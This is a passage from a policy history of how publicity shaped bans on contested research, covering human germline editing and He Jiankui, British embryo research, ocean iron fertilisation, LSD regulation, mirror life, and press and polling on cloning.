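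The moderate critics lost along with the virologists. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued with the virologists for a decade, and in 2024 they came close to getting the system they wanted. It was replaced before it could be tried, and Lipsitch cannot tell whether the replacement will stop too much research or too little.

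## Human germline editing, 2015 to 2026: bans before and after the first edited children

Many countries had outlawed human germline editing years before anyone had a reliable way of doing it, whereas the flu researchers of 2011 did their experiments before the US government had specific rules for such work.

### Laws older than CRISPR

The cloning protocol was later added to the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention. The convention permits changing a person's genes only if the aim is not to alter the genes of that person's descendants. Most European Union countries have ratified the convention, and Germany, Canada and Australia have their own statutes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024).

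The 2014 survey *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* covered 39 countries. Twenty-five prohibited germline modification by law and four by guidelines. Nine had ambiguous rules, and one had restrictive rules that fell short of a ban. The same article describes an earlier check of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, 13 of which prohibited germline modification. The exception was the United States, where the FDA regulated clinical trials and the NIH imposed its own limits.

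The 2024 review *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that few of these laws mention gene editing, because legislators wrote them before it existed. Older publicity about gene therapy may have influenced them, but publicity from 2015 onward can explain much less of the legislation here than in the other three fields.

### Two appeals and an experiment

With earlier editing tools, researchers had to design a new protein for every stretch of DNA they wanted to cut. CRISPR needs only a new piece of guide RNA, which is quicker and cheaper to make. According to Guttinger's *Trust in Science* (2017), eighteen people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss the consequences.

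Two public appeals appeared that spring. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, a company developing gene-editing treatments whose changes patients would not pass on to their children, and his group feared that a public outcry over embryos would damage that work. In *Science*, a larger group that included Paul Berg, David Baltimore and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, wrote that scientists should "strongly discourage" any attempt to produce a child from an edited embryo, but that laboratory research on CRISPR's accuracy should continue.

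Lanphier's article came out in March 2015, before the first embryo-editing experiment was published, although Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, present it as a condemnation of that experiment. Lanphier's group was, however, expecting papers of this kind. Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University published the experiment in April, after *Nature* and *Science* had rejected it. The team tried to repair HBB, the gene that is faulty in the blood disease beta-thalassaemia, in embryos that hospitals had discarded because they could not develop. The repair succeeded in only a few embryos, and CRISPR also cut DNA in the wrong places.

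Most Western scientists disapproved of Huang's experiment at first. Doudna thought researchers still had much to learn from mice and monkeys. But the stem cell biologist George Daley pointed out that Huang had kept within the accepted 14-day limit for growing embryos, and *Nature* named Huang among the year's important scientists. In February 2016 the British licensing authority approved a project to edit human embryos. Within five years of the experiment, scientists had published more than ten papers on germline editing.

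Lanphier's appeal therefore failed within a year, while scientists kept to the narrower appeal in *Science* until 2018. Like Berg's 1974 letter, the *Science* appeal asked for a limited halt that disrupted most researchers' work very little. But Berg could appeal to the agency that funded the work. In 2015 the NIH had no embryo-editing grants to withhold, because Congress did not let it fund such research.

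That December almost 500 people attended an international summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

### The American budget rider

Since fiscal 2016, Congress has included a rider (a condition attached to a spending bill) against embryo editing in the law that funds the FDA, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

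Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people in the United States must first apply to the FDA. The trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving applications for research in which scientists deliberately create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change, and it prevents any such application from taking effect (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The 30 days therefore never start, and the FDA cannot approve a trial however good the evidence for it.

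Unlike most funding bans, this rider also restricts private companies, because it withholds money from the regulator whose permission they need. Privately funded laboratory research that is not intended to start a pregnancy remains legal because it does not need that permission. The rider also blocks the mitochondrial procedure that British law now allows.

Timing is the main reason to link the rider to the scientists' publicity. Congress adopted it in the same year as the two appeals and Huang's paper, after leaving heritable changes to the FDA for two decades. But the *Science* group had wanted more research and then a decision, whereas the rider lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it, regardless of what researchers have learned.

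In 2019, an early version of the House bill omitted the rider. The House Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote that June at Representative Robert Aderholt's request. News of the first edited children had come out about six months earlier, which probably made the rider hard to oppose.

The prohibition appears to be still in force. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, treated it as current in September 2026. The House had renewed the rider that June as section 734 of its bill for fiscal 2027. Newberger and colleagues, who practise FDA law, suggested that section 734 might be a step towards tighter constraints, although the rule was already a decade old. On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills for fiscal 2027. Congress normally keeps agencies running on the previous year's terms, including riders, until a budget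 is finished.

### He Jiankui's announcement

He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, prepared for publicity more carefully than any of the would-be cloners had. He employed an American publicist, Ryan Ferrell, and gave interviews to the Associated Press before the news was public. His team recorded YouTube videos that presented the births as a medical advance.

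On 25 November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* found He Jiankui's trial in a public registry and reported it before he could announce it himself. The Associated Press story and his videos followed within hours. Three days later he defended the work at the second international summit on genome editing, in Hong Kong.

The twins' father had HIV, and He Jiankui had used CRISPR on the embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. The summit's organisers, whom Baltimore chaired, called the experiment irresponsible. They cited an inadequate medical reason, a badly designed protocol, poor protection of the participants and a lack of transparency, according to KQED (2018).

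Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, thinks that He Jiankui expected the world to treat him as a hero. The early leak spoiled his planned launch but probably did not change the consequences, because governments were reacting to the birth of two edited children, which a well-managed launch would also have revealed. It is harder to say what would have happened if he had kept the births secret. The authorities could not have punished an experiment they knew nothing about, but several people outside China already knew, and he would hardly have been treated more leniently if the secret had come out.

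Greely, who co-wrote the *Science* appeal, named seven academics who had talked to He Jiankui about editing embryos. All said they had discouraged him. Several suspected that he was going ahead anyway, and a few knew about the pregnancies months before the births became public, but none of them told anyone. One, the Stanford scientist Matthew Porteus, said he had considered telling someone but did not know whom to tell. In 1971 Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg directly, and Berg stopped. The seven had already tried speaking to He directly, and in 2018 there was no obvious person to contact next.

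He Jiankui also cited the profession's advice in his defence. In 2017 the US National Academies had written that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" one day, if there were compelling medical reasons and laboratory studies had first shown the technique to be safe. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, accused the summit's organisers of complicity because He Jiankui had taken such reports as permission. It seems unfair to blame the reports, since his experiment met neither condition.

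### China's response

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Prosecutors had to use this general offence because the 2003 guidelines he violated carried no criminal penalty.

China introduced new rules quickly, as Zou and colleagues describe. In July 2019 the government planned a national ethics committee for science, which it established in 2021. The new Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, included an article on research with human genes and embryos. That December the legislature made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos, with a maximum sentence more than twice as long as the one He Jiankui had received. In 2023 the government revised its rules on ethical review to cover gene editing more directly.

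Work on some of the laws that followed the scandal had begun before it. China issued regulations on human genetic resources in May 2019, six months after the announcement, but the science ministry had submitted a draft in January 2016. The new criminal offense involving embryos is more likely to have resulted from the scandal. Zou and colleagues credit the scandal with moving such violations from low-level administrative rules into statutes, and their history of Chinese policy includes no comparable draft from before 2018.

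In 2015, Chinese ethicists disagreed with their Western colleagues about editing embryos in the laboratory, but not about using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Qiu Renzong, one of the best-known Chinese ethicists, defended Huang's experiment but wanted heritable editing prohibited. The new crime makes the same distinction, so the scandal did not end embryo research in China, whereas a carelessly drafted cloning law might have.

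In July 2024 a Chinese government ethics committee issued guidelines calling any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed". Before that could change, scientists would have to resolve the questions of safety and effectiveness, and there would have to be a broad social consensus. Zou and colleagues find the tone of the guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy. Any such trial would still have to comply with the criminal law.

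### The failed call for a global moratorium

More than 100 activists, bioethicists and scientists asked the Hong Kong summit to call on governments and the United Nations for a moratorium. The organisers refused. Baltimore said that "draconian bans would be antithetical to the goals of science". Straight after He Jiankui's talk, Baltimore had said that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who helped to organise the summit, disagreed, telling reporters of He Jiankui that "the failure was his".

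The organisers went further and said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Greely objected that their statement left out the 2015 condition that society should agree first. The omission was strangely timed, because news that someone had ignored the condition had broken only days earlier. Many readers could take the statement to mean that scientists would settle the technical questions and then decide for everyone.

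In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, published a call for a moratorium in *Nature*. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could go ahead if it gave notice and had public support. Laboratory research and the treatment of existing patients would continue. Zhang had asked for a moratorium as the Hong Kong summit opened four months earlier, accepted the organisers' refusal when it closed, and then changed his position again by signing the article.

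No international agreement followed. The American and British academies convened a commission, which in 2020 made eleven recommendations for how clinical use might eventually proceed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The World Health Organization published a governance framework the same year and promised to review it within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, a 2026 paper on policy in Africa, reports that the review had not appeared by the end of 2025 and calls the global system fragmented and largely voluntary.

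Greely considered the call partly "political theater" because the United States, Britain, most of Europe and apparently China already prohibited the work, and earlier statements by scientists amounted to a moratorium with conditions for ending it. This argument is good for countries with enforceable laws but weaker for a country like China in 2018, whose written rule had not stopped anybody. A pledge between governments might have pushed such countries to add penalties, although China added them without a pledge.

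### What national policies said in 2020

For *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues looked for policies in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They distinguished editing embryos in the laboratory from using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The table combines their counts with further detail from a Dalhousie University release (2020).

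| Policy | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, no exceptions | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibited, with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Indeterminate, or no specific policy | 62 | 21 |
| Total | 96 | 96 |

Heritable editing was prohibited in 75 countries and explicitly permitted in none. Of the 62 countries that neither permitted nor prohibited laboratory research on germline editing, 56 had no policy on it and six had unclear policies.

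The researchers counted codes, guidelines and treaties as well as laws, so a "prohibition" here can be a statute with prison terms or a professional guideline with no penalty. When a critic questioned their classifications, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier re* that they had categorised the texts and had not tried to predict how courts would apply them. The count is therefore a better measure of how widely governments disapprove of heritable editing than of how many could stop it. Two of the researchers also worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which used the results to argue that the world was close to a consensus and that a global agreement was within reach.

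Prohibition was already normal before the first appeals. Bans by law or guideline covered 74 percent of the countries in the 2014 survey and 78 percent in the later one. Because the two surveys covered different countries and sorted their policies differently, these figures cannot establish a trend or show that He Jiankui had little effect on bans outside China.

### The start-ups and the ten-year moratorium

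In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, though their call has no legal force. Their members mostly develop treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, so they had the same commercial reason as Lanphier ten years earlier to keep their work separate from heritable editing.

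Three months later the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced the Manhattan Project, a company to edit embryos. It was the first company to say publicly that it planned to produce gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Tie wanted to work "in the light, with transparency", which seems to be a reply to He Jiankui's secrecy. She had been briefly married to him, but said that he had no part in the company. Greely told Stein (2025) that when Silicon Valley moves fast in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies".

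Two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, had similar ambitions, according to Undark (2026). Tie's company, by then renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September Origin's researchers were testing their method on cells in New York, and that the company hoped to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

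The rider would block any American trial by the three surviving companies. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might relax the rules because it supports fertility treatment and dislikes regulation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to another route, the "Right to Try" laws in several states, which let patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. That route looks doubtful, because a state normally cannot override a federal prohibition, and an embryo is not the kind of patient those laws were meant for.

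So far the start-ups' publicity has not led to a new American restriction, though the House kept the existing one. Congress may see no need for another, which would make the case a poor test of whether announcements lead to bans. The publicity may even be moving scientists' opinion towards looser rules. A 2026 column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who privately favour a more liberal approach but keep quiet, probably because of what happened to He Jiankui.

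South Africa has come closest to allowing heritable editing. Its health department issued guidelines in May 2024 that Zou and colleagues find more encouraging than those of other countries. In November 2026 the University of the Witwatersrand reported on a national dialogue about whether the country should allow heritable editing and for what purposes.

### Guttinger's objection to the pause

The *Science* group modelled its appeal on Asilomar, hoping that it too would win public trust without outside regulation. Guttinger argued in 2017 that the Asilomar model could not work for embryos.

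In this account, Asilomar's method was to contain the modified bacteria first, then study them in containment to find out how dangerous they were. Airlines similarly banned passengers from using electronic devices during take-off and landing while engineers tested for interference in empty aircraft on the ground, and lifted the ban when the tests were reassuring. The method works only if researchers can answer the safety question in containment.

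Researchers can contain edited embryos by not implanting them in a womb, because an embryo cannot survive outside the laboratory or spread its genes unless it becomes a person who has children. They can still check whether CRISPR cuts in the right place, since any error happens within the first days. But they also need to know whether an accurate edit will harm the person who grows from the embryo, because a gene may have several functions and some effects may appear only in adulthood. To find out, someone would have to implant the embryo and wait decades, which would end the containment meant to make the research safe.

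Guttinger considered two possible solutions. Animal experiments can give early warning of problems, but regulators do not accept them as the final test of a new medicine. Growing embryos beyond 14 days would reveal more about early development but nothing about later life.

Guttinger's argument explains why a germline moratorium is so hard to end on evidence alone, but it gives less reason to think that one can never end. Every new medicine has a first human patient, and regulators let trials begin when the remaining risk seems acceptable. Edited children are a harder case because they cannot consent and may pass editing errors to their own children. Yet Britain accepted the same difficulties when it allowed mitochondrial donation, after laboratory research and a vote in Parliament. Guttinger's standard would have required Britain to refuse.

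The comparison also overstates Asilomar's success. Guttinger concedes that critics still dispute whether contained experiments answered the safety questions about modified organisms, but sets the dispute aside for the sake of argument. In Cambridge, earning trust took a residents' review board and a binding ordinance as well as containment. No equivalent board has examined embryo editing in the United States.

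Guttinger assumed the first step and doubted only the second, writing that a ban on clinical use was "enough to achieve full containment". That was true biologically. But while a recombinant bacterium had to overcome airlocks and weakened genes to escape, a scientist needed only a willing clinic to use an edited embryo, and He Jiankui had one a year later.

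## Cases that went differently: embryo research, ocean fertilisation, LSD and mirror life

Parliament licensed British embryo research in 1990, five years after the House of Commons had backed a ban by more than three to one. The biology cases so far suggest that research people oppose on moral grounds tends to be banned, and that a startling announcement speeds this up. The British case is an exception to the first of these patterns.

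### Embryo research in Britain

The birth of Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), caused a sensation and considerable alarm in 1978. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, Peter Braude, a Cambridge clinician who later campaigned for embryo research, could compare the reaction only to the response to He Jiankui forty years later. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its report of July 1984 recommended that Parliament give the human embryo some legal protection and create an authority to license fertility treatment and research.

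The committee proposed letting scientists study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time in a freezer, and making it a crime to continue after that. At about that age a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo soon loses the ability to split into twins. Supporters of the limit argued that until then there was no distinct individual to protect. A limit set in days is also easy for an inspector to check. But the limit could not satisfy people who thought an embryo deserved full protection from the moment of fertilisation.

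Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the report that autumn opposed embryo research, and one peer called it "murder in a moral sense". In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient. The Commons supported it on 15 February 1985 by 238 votes to 66.

By then three Cambridge researchers, Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had been campaigning for almost three months. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011), a detailed history of these events, relies on archives, but Johnson was on the winning side. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which funded the Cambridge work, wanted to keep a low profile, and its secretary did not want to encourage scientists to write to *The Times*. The researchers wrote anyway, lobbied ministers,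 organised a discussion in the House of Commons and joined forces with a birth control group that already had political contacts. Braude corresponded with Channel 4 News about its coverage, and in the same week David Nicholas instructed the channel's programme directors not to illustrate reports on embryo experiments with pictures of developed fetuses.

After the February vote the MRC assigned a member of its staff to help. Scientists wrote briefings for MPs and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night while a committee worked on amendments. The bill's opponents then made long speeches to prevent a final vote, and in June it ran out of time. The research survived that year more because of this delay than because MPs had been persuaded. The bill came back in later sessions and again won majorities, according to a motion in Hansard (1988). But only 304 of the 650 MPs had voted in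 February 1985, so the first result may have exaggerated the whole House's opposition to the research.

The campaigners' best argument was about genetic disease. Doctors hoped to test IVF embryos for inherited disorders and transfer only the healthy ones, a technique now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when interviewers asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. The argument also divided the bill's supporters. Powell approved of testing embryos and insisted that his bill allowed it. The chairman of an anti-abortion lawyers' association then withdrew his support.

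Embryo testing was still mostly a promise. The embryologist Anne McLaren, who had sat on the Warnock committee, called it a "last resort" in an article she submitted in July 1984. In March 1985, a month after the Powell vote, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that the means were "almost to hand". Theodosiou and Johnson find little serious work on testing human embryos before 1986, and argue that Powell's demands for evidence helped to start it. A London team announced the first pregnancies from tested embryos five days before the Commons vote of 1990. Antinori and Zavos also promised a medical advance to a hostile public, but they never produced one.

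The researchers also gave wavering politicians a system of control to vote for. In early 1985 the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected laboratories. Applicants had to explain why they could not use another species, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*, a history of research on human development. Ministers later offered MPs a choice between licensing research and in effect banning it, which The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* called "a neat sidestep". Meanwhile the scientists' lobby had become a formal campaign group, Progress, supported by disability charities. Its January 1988 briefing for MPs devoted 28 lines to preventing disability and five to IVF.

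The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990. It made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and it adopted the 14-day limit. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff, describes the new regulator, which made scientists publicly accountable, as crucial to the Act's passage for that reason.

A moral dispute over embryos therefore need not end in a ban, or in a deadlock like the one in Congress over cloning. It is harder to say how much the campaigners' openness achieved by itself, because they also had five years to campaign and a licensing scheme that was already running. American scientists had patients on their side in the cloning debates too, but Congress had no licensing authority to hand the problem to.

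### Planktos and iron in the ocean

In some parts of the ocean, microscopic algae grow slowly because the water contains too little iron. The oceanographer John Martin joked in 1988 that half a tanker of iron would bring on an ice age. He reasoned that iron would make the algae multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and that some of the carbon would sink when they died. From 1993 researchers tested this at sea. The iron usually made the algae bloom, but the carbon often stayed near the surface. In one month-long experiment in the North Pacific, only 8 percent of the carbon sank below 120 metres, according to Strong, Cullen and Chisholm (2009) in *Ocean Fertilization*.

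Planktos, a Californian company, announced in early 2007 that it would spread iron near the Galápagos Islands that June. It planned to sell carbon credits based on the result. Its head, Russ George, had just turned a small nonprofit research group into a publicly traded business (*Carbon Discredit*, Popular Science, 2008).

Greenpeace had raised ocean fertilisation eight years earlier with governments belonging to the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, but they had made no decision. After Planktos announced its plan, the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation body IUCN all submitted papers about it. Within months the scientific advisers to the convention and its successor, the London Protocol, issued a statement of concern, according to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that hosts both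 treaties. Because the objection was old, the announcement is a good explanation for why officials acted in 2007. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) also credits the Planktos proposal with prompting them.

The resulting decisions sound stronger than they are.

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Parties to the London treaties | Large-scale fertilisation is not justified at present | Advice to governments |
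| May 2008 | Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity | No fertilisation until science and global controls are adequate, except small studies in coastal waters | A request |
| October 2008 | Parties to the London treaties | Governments should allow only legitimate scientific research | Not binding in itself, but interprets binding rules on dumping |
| October 2013 | Parties to the London Protocol | Governments must forbid fertilisation, but may issue permits for research | Binding only after two-thirds of the parties ratify it |

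In February 2008 Planktos announced that it was postponing its project indefinitely because it could not raise enough money (Planktos 2008). It blamed "a highly effective disinformation campaign" by opponents of carbon offsets, although the weak science may also have put investors off. The publicity that the company needed to attract money had also attracted critics, and the shortage of money stopped the voyage while the treaty parties were still working out what their rules covered.

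In January 2009 the German ship *Polarstern* was halfway across the South Atlantic, on its way to fertilise a patch of the Southern Ocean, when campaigners accused the scientists of breaking the 2008 biodiversity moratorium. Germany's research ministry halted the experiment, then let it continue after several environmental assessments. The scientists put 10 tonnes of iron sulphate into the water, far from any coast. The moratorium had enough political weight to delay the experiment but not to prevent it. Some scientists had already attacked the limit to coastal waters as "arbitrary, and counter-productive", according to a 2008 IMO document. The same document classes the biodiversity decision as "Political/Policy".

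In July 2012 another group, in which George was a leading figure, fertilised a large area off Canada's west coast. The treaty parties again expressed concern and adopted the 2013 amendment. Columbia Law School counted 55 parties to the protocol in January 2025, so the amendment needed 37 ratifications. Nine countries had accepted it by late 2025, according to the IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. The same page states that the 2008 resolution "bans all large-scale fertilization", but the resolution says only that governments should not allow it. Campaigners such as the HOME Alliance (2026) still speak of a "de facto moratorium", which is a fairer description.

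Companies have turned to other ways of storing carbon in the sea, such as adding ground rock or sinking seaweed. The amendment does not yet list these methods, and governments disagree about whether anyone should profit from them. In 2024 Germany said commercial deployment was not justifiable at this stage, while the United States wanted private money to help develop the field. In their 2025 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties noted the growing number of such projects and agreed on a plan to win more ratifications.

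Strong and colleagues had argued that scientists already knew enough to abandon iron fertilisation as a climate remedy, but should keep using it in small experiments to learn how ocean ecosystems work. They traced much of the trouble to a cycle in which each experiment attracted journalists and entrepreneurs, who then made the next experiment look like a step towards altering the climate. Researchers who had made no promises had to answer for those made by a company.

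### Timothy Leary and the 1962 drug law

Timothy Leary, a psychologist who taught at Harvard until 1963, urged Americans to take LSD and became the drug's most famous advocate. The dates do not fit very well with the popular account, in which his encouragement of recreational use panicked politicians into banning the drug and so ended psychiatric research on it.

In October 1962 Congress changed the rules for testing all new medicines after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. Until then the Swiss manufacturer Sandoz had supplied LSD quite freely to doctors who wanted to experiment with it. The new law required researchers to get FDA clearance before testing an unapproved drug on people, and companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked before selling it. Leary was still little known outside Harvard, and his advocacy had nothing to do with thalidomide.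 Congress restricted the manufacture and sale of LSD only in 1965, made possession a federal crime in 1968 and put the drug in the most tightly controlled category in 1970.

In *Efficacy and Enlightenment*, a 2014 article on the clinical trials that followed the 1962 law, the historian Matthew Oram argued that problems with the research contributed as much to the decline of LSD therapy as the controversy over recreational use. In a controlled trial, some patients receive the treatment and others a substitute, ideally without knowing which, but a patient who has taken a strong dose of LSD can usually tell. Psychiatrists also used the drug to intensify psychotherapy, not expecting it to cure anyone by itself, and thought the result depended on the surroundings and on how well the therapist had prepared the patient. Researchers who standardised these things to make a trial rigorous could weaken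 the treatment they were testing. Without convincing proof that it worked, LSD could not become an approved medicine, regardless of its status under criminal law.

Leary's fame still probably helped the later bans to pass, and Sandoz stopped supplying LSD in 1966, in the middle of the public controversy. But those laws left room for authorised research, some of which continued into the 1970s. A general change in drug regulation had also made the research harder before most politicians had heard of Leary, so an account based only on him and the 1970 law would be incomplete.

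### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and doing so may take another 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research institute RAND.

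In December 2024 an international group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* about the dangers of creating such bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The organisms that normally prey on bacteria might also be unable to consume it. It could then spread and infect people, animals and plants.

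Some of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Synthetic biologists had hoped to use mirror bacteria to manufacture long-lasting drugs. Their enthusiasm faded when they discussed the idea with scientists in other fields, The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports. Berg had also changed his plans after a colleague from outside his laboratory objected, but he gave up an experiment that his student was ready to do. The mirror-life group believes that nobody is now trying to make these bacteria, which would make a halt much easier for scientists to agree to.

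The group called for a moratorium and a public discussion, according to *Mirror Life*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The discussion has happened. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings or talks, and scientists also discussed the subject at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in 2025. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The group organises meetings through this fund, so some of the institutional interest is a result of its own persistence.

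Governments have moved more slowly. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing the creation of mirror life was proving harder than people might think. In November, Glickstein described policy discussions as still emerging. The American funding ban of July 2026 might already cover a federally funded attempt to make a mirror bacterium.

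Almost everyone in the debate opposes creating a mirror organism, and the harder question is how early in the research restrictions should begin. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and may make useful medicines. The National Academies workshop therefore discussed rules for the technical milestones that come before a living mirror cell. An earlier rule leaves a wider margin of safety but also stops more harmless chemistry, much as a broad cloning law can stop research that would never lead to a child.

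The warning also publicised a danger that few people had thought about, which could in principle give someone the idea of creating mirror life. RAND's researchers have considered this problem. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, and that the United States should start by talking to other scientific powers, especially China. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) offers guidance on how to discuss the danger in public. Berg's group had no such guidance in 1974, and neither did Fouchier when he described his virus to a reporter.

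## What studies of press coverage and public opinion show

Most Americans objected to human cloning before anyone had cloned a sheep, and the announcements of the following years hardly changed their minds. Because so many people were already opposed, publicity could have done little to bring about a ban by turning the public against cloning. Opinion was less settled on cloning embryos for medicine and on editing genes to prevent disease, and pollsters could get very different answers by changing a few words in their questions.

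### How the press framed cloning and stem cells

*Cloning: A study in news production* (Priest, 2001) examined coverage in elite US newspapers up to and just after Dolly became famous. Priest found the furore remarkable more for bringing ethics into mainstream reporting on biotechnology, where it had been uncommon, than for any lasting effect on opinion or policy. In 1975 the organisers at Asilomar had kept the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. After Dolly, scientists probably found it harder to confine a public debate to safety. However, Priest studied newspaper coverage and did not examine votes.

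The amount of press coverage does not reliably predict what lawmakers do. By one count of articles, Richard Seed's cloning plan of January 1998 received more immediate attention than most other events in biotechnology over about four years, including the news in June 2000 that scientists had finished mapping the human genome. Yet in February 1998 the Senate declined to take up a ban.

The timing of coverage can mislead too. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, argued that media attention both reflects and shapes who decides an issue and with what outcome. Politicians generate articles by holding hearings and scheduling votes, so a burst of coverage before a vote may be a result of the coming vote. After Dolly, the coverage clearly came before the political response, since President Clinton barred federal funding nine days after the news.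 But nine days is very little time for coverage to shift public opinion and for that shift to influence the president. The coverage more likely alerted officials directly.

Matthew Nisbet and colleagues analysed American press coverage of the embryonic stem cell dispute from 1998 to 2000 and found that supporters and opponents both told dramatic stories suited to the policy they wanted. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes Nisbet as saying that 30 percent of stem-cell coverage in 2002 was "in the context of the cloning issue". The think tank complained that this helped opponents of the research, because fears about armies of identical people spread to unrelated work. Nisbet also reviewed more than 150 polls on stem cells. According to Ohio State University's *As stem cell debate heats up public still uninformed and undecided*, some of them indicated that opponents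 of funding would do best by linking the research to abortion.

In *Beliefs about science and news frames in audience evaluations*, researchers varied how news stories presented stem-cell research and asked people to rate its ethics, credibility and usefulness. The presentation affected only the ethics ratings. People judged the ethics of embryonic and adult stem-cell research very differently when a story described a political conflict, but alike when it described scientific progress. Coverage of a fight in Congress may therefore make embryonic stem-cell research look more morally troubling, even if the journalist takes no side.

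Politicians had limited control over this process. *President's power to frame stem cell views limited* (2010) tested a top-down model of communication against news coverage and opinion in the three years before George W. Bush vetoed a bill to lift restrictions on embryo research, and the model failed. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who found embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable rose from 52 percent in May 2002 to 61 percent in May 2006. Bush's position lost public support, but his veto kept the restrictions in place.

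### Polls on cloning before and after the announcements

The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls* collects more than 60 surveys on human biotechnology. It includes results both favorable and unfavorable to the center's campaign against heritable editing. The table shows polls taken around the main cloning announcements.

| Date | Latest publicity | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
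|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | Before Dolly | Is cloning a good or a bad thing to do? | 14% | 75% |
| February 1997 | Dolly | Should human cloning be allowed if it becomes possible? | 10% | 87% |
| March 1997 | Dolly | Is it acceptable to use cloning to reproduce humans? | 5% | 89% |
| January 1998 | Seed | Same question | 6% | 89% |
| April 2001 | Antinori and Zavos | Same question | 6% | 90% |
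| May 2001 | Antinori and Zavos | Is human cloning morally acceptable? | 7% | 88% |
| May 2003 | Clonaid | Same question | 8% | 90% |

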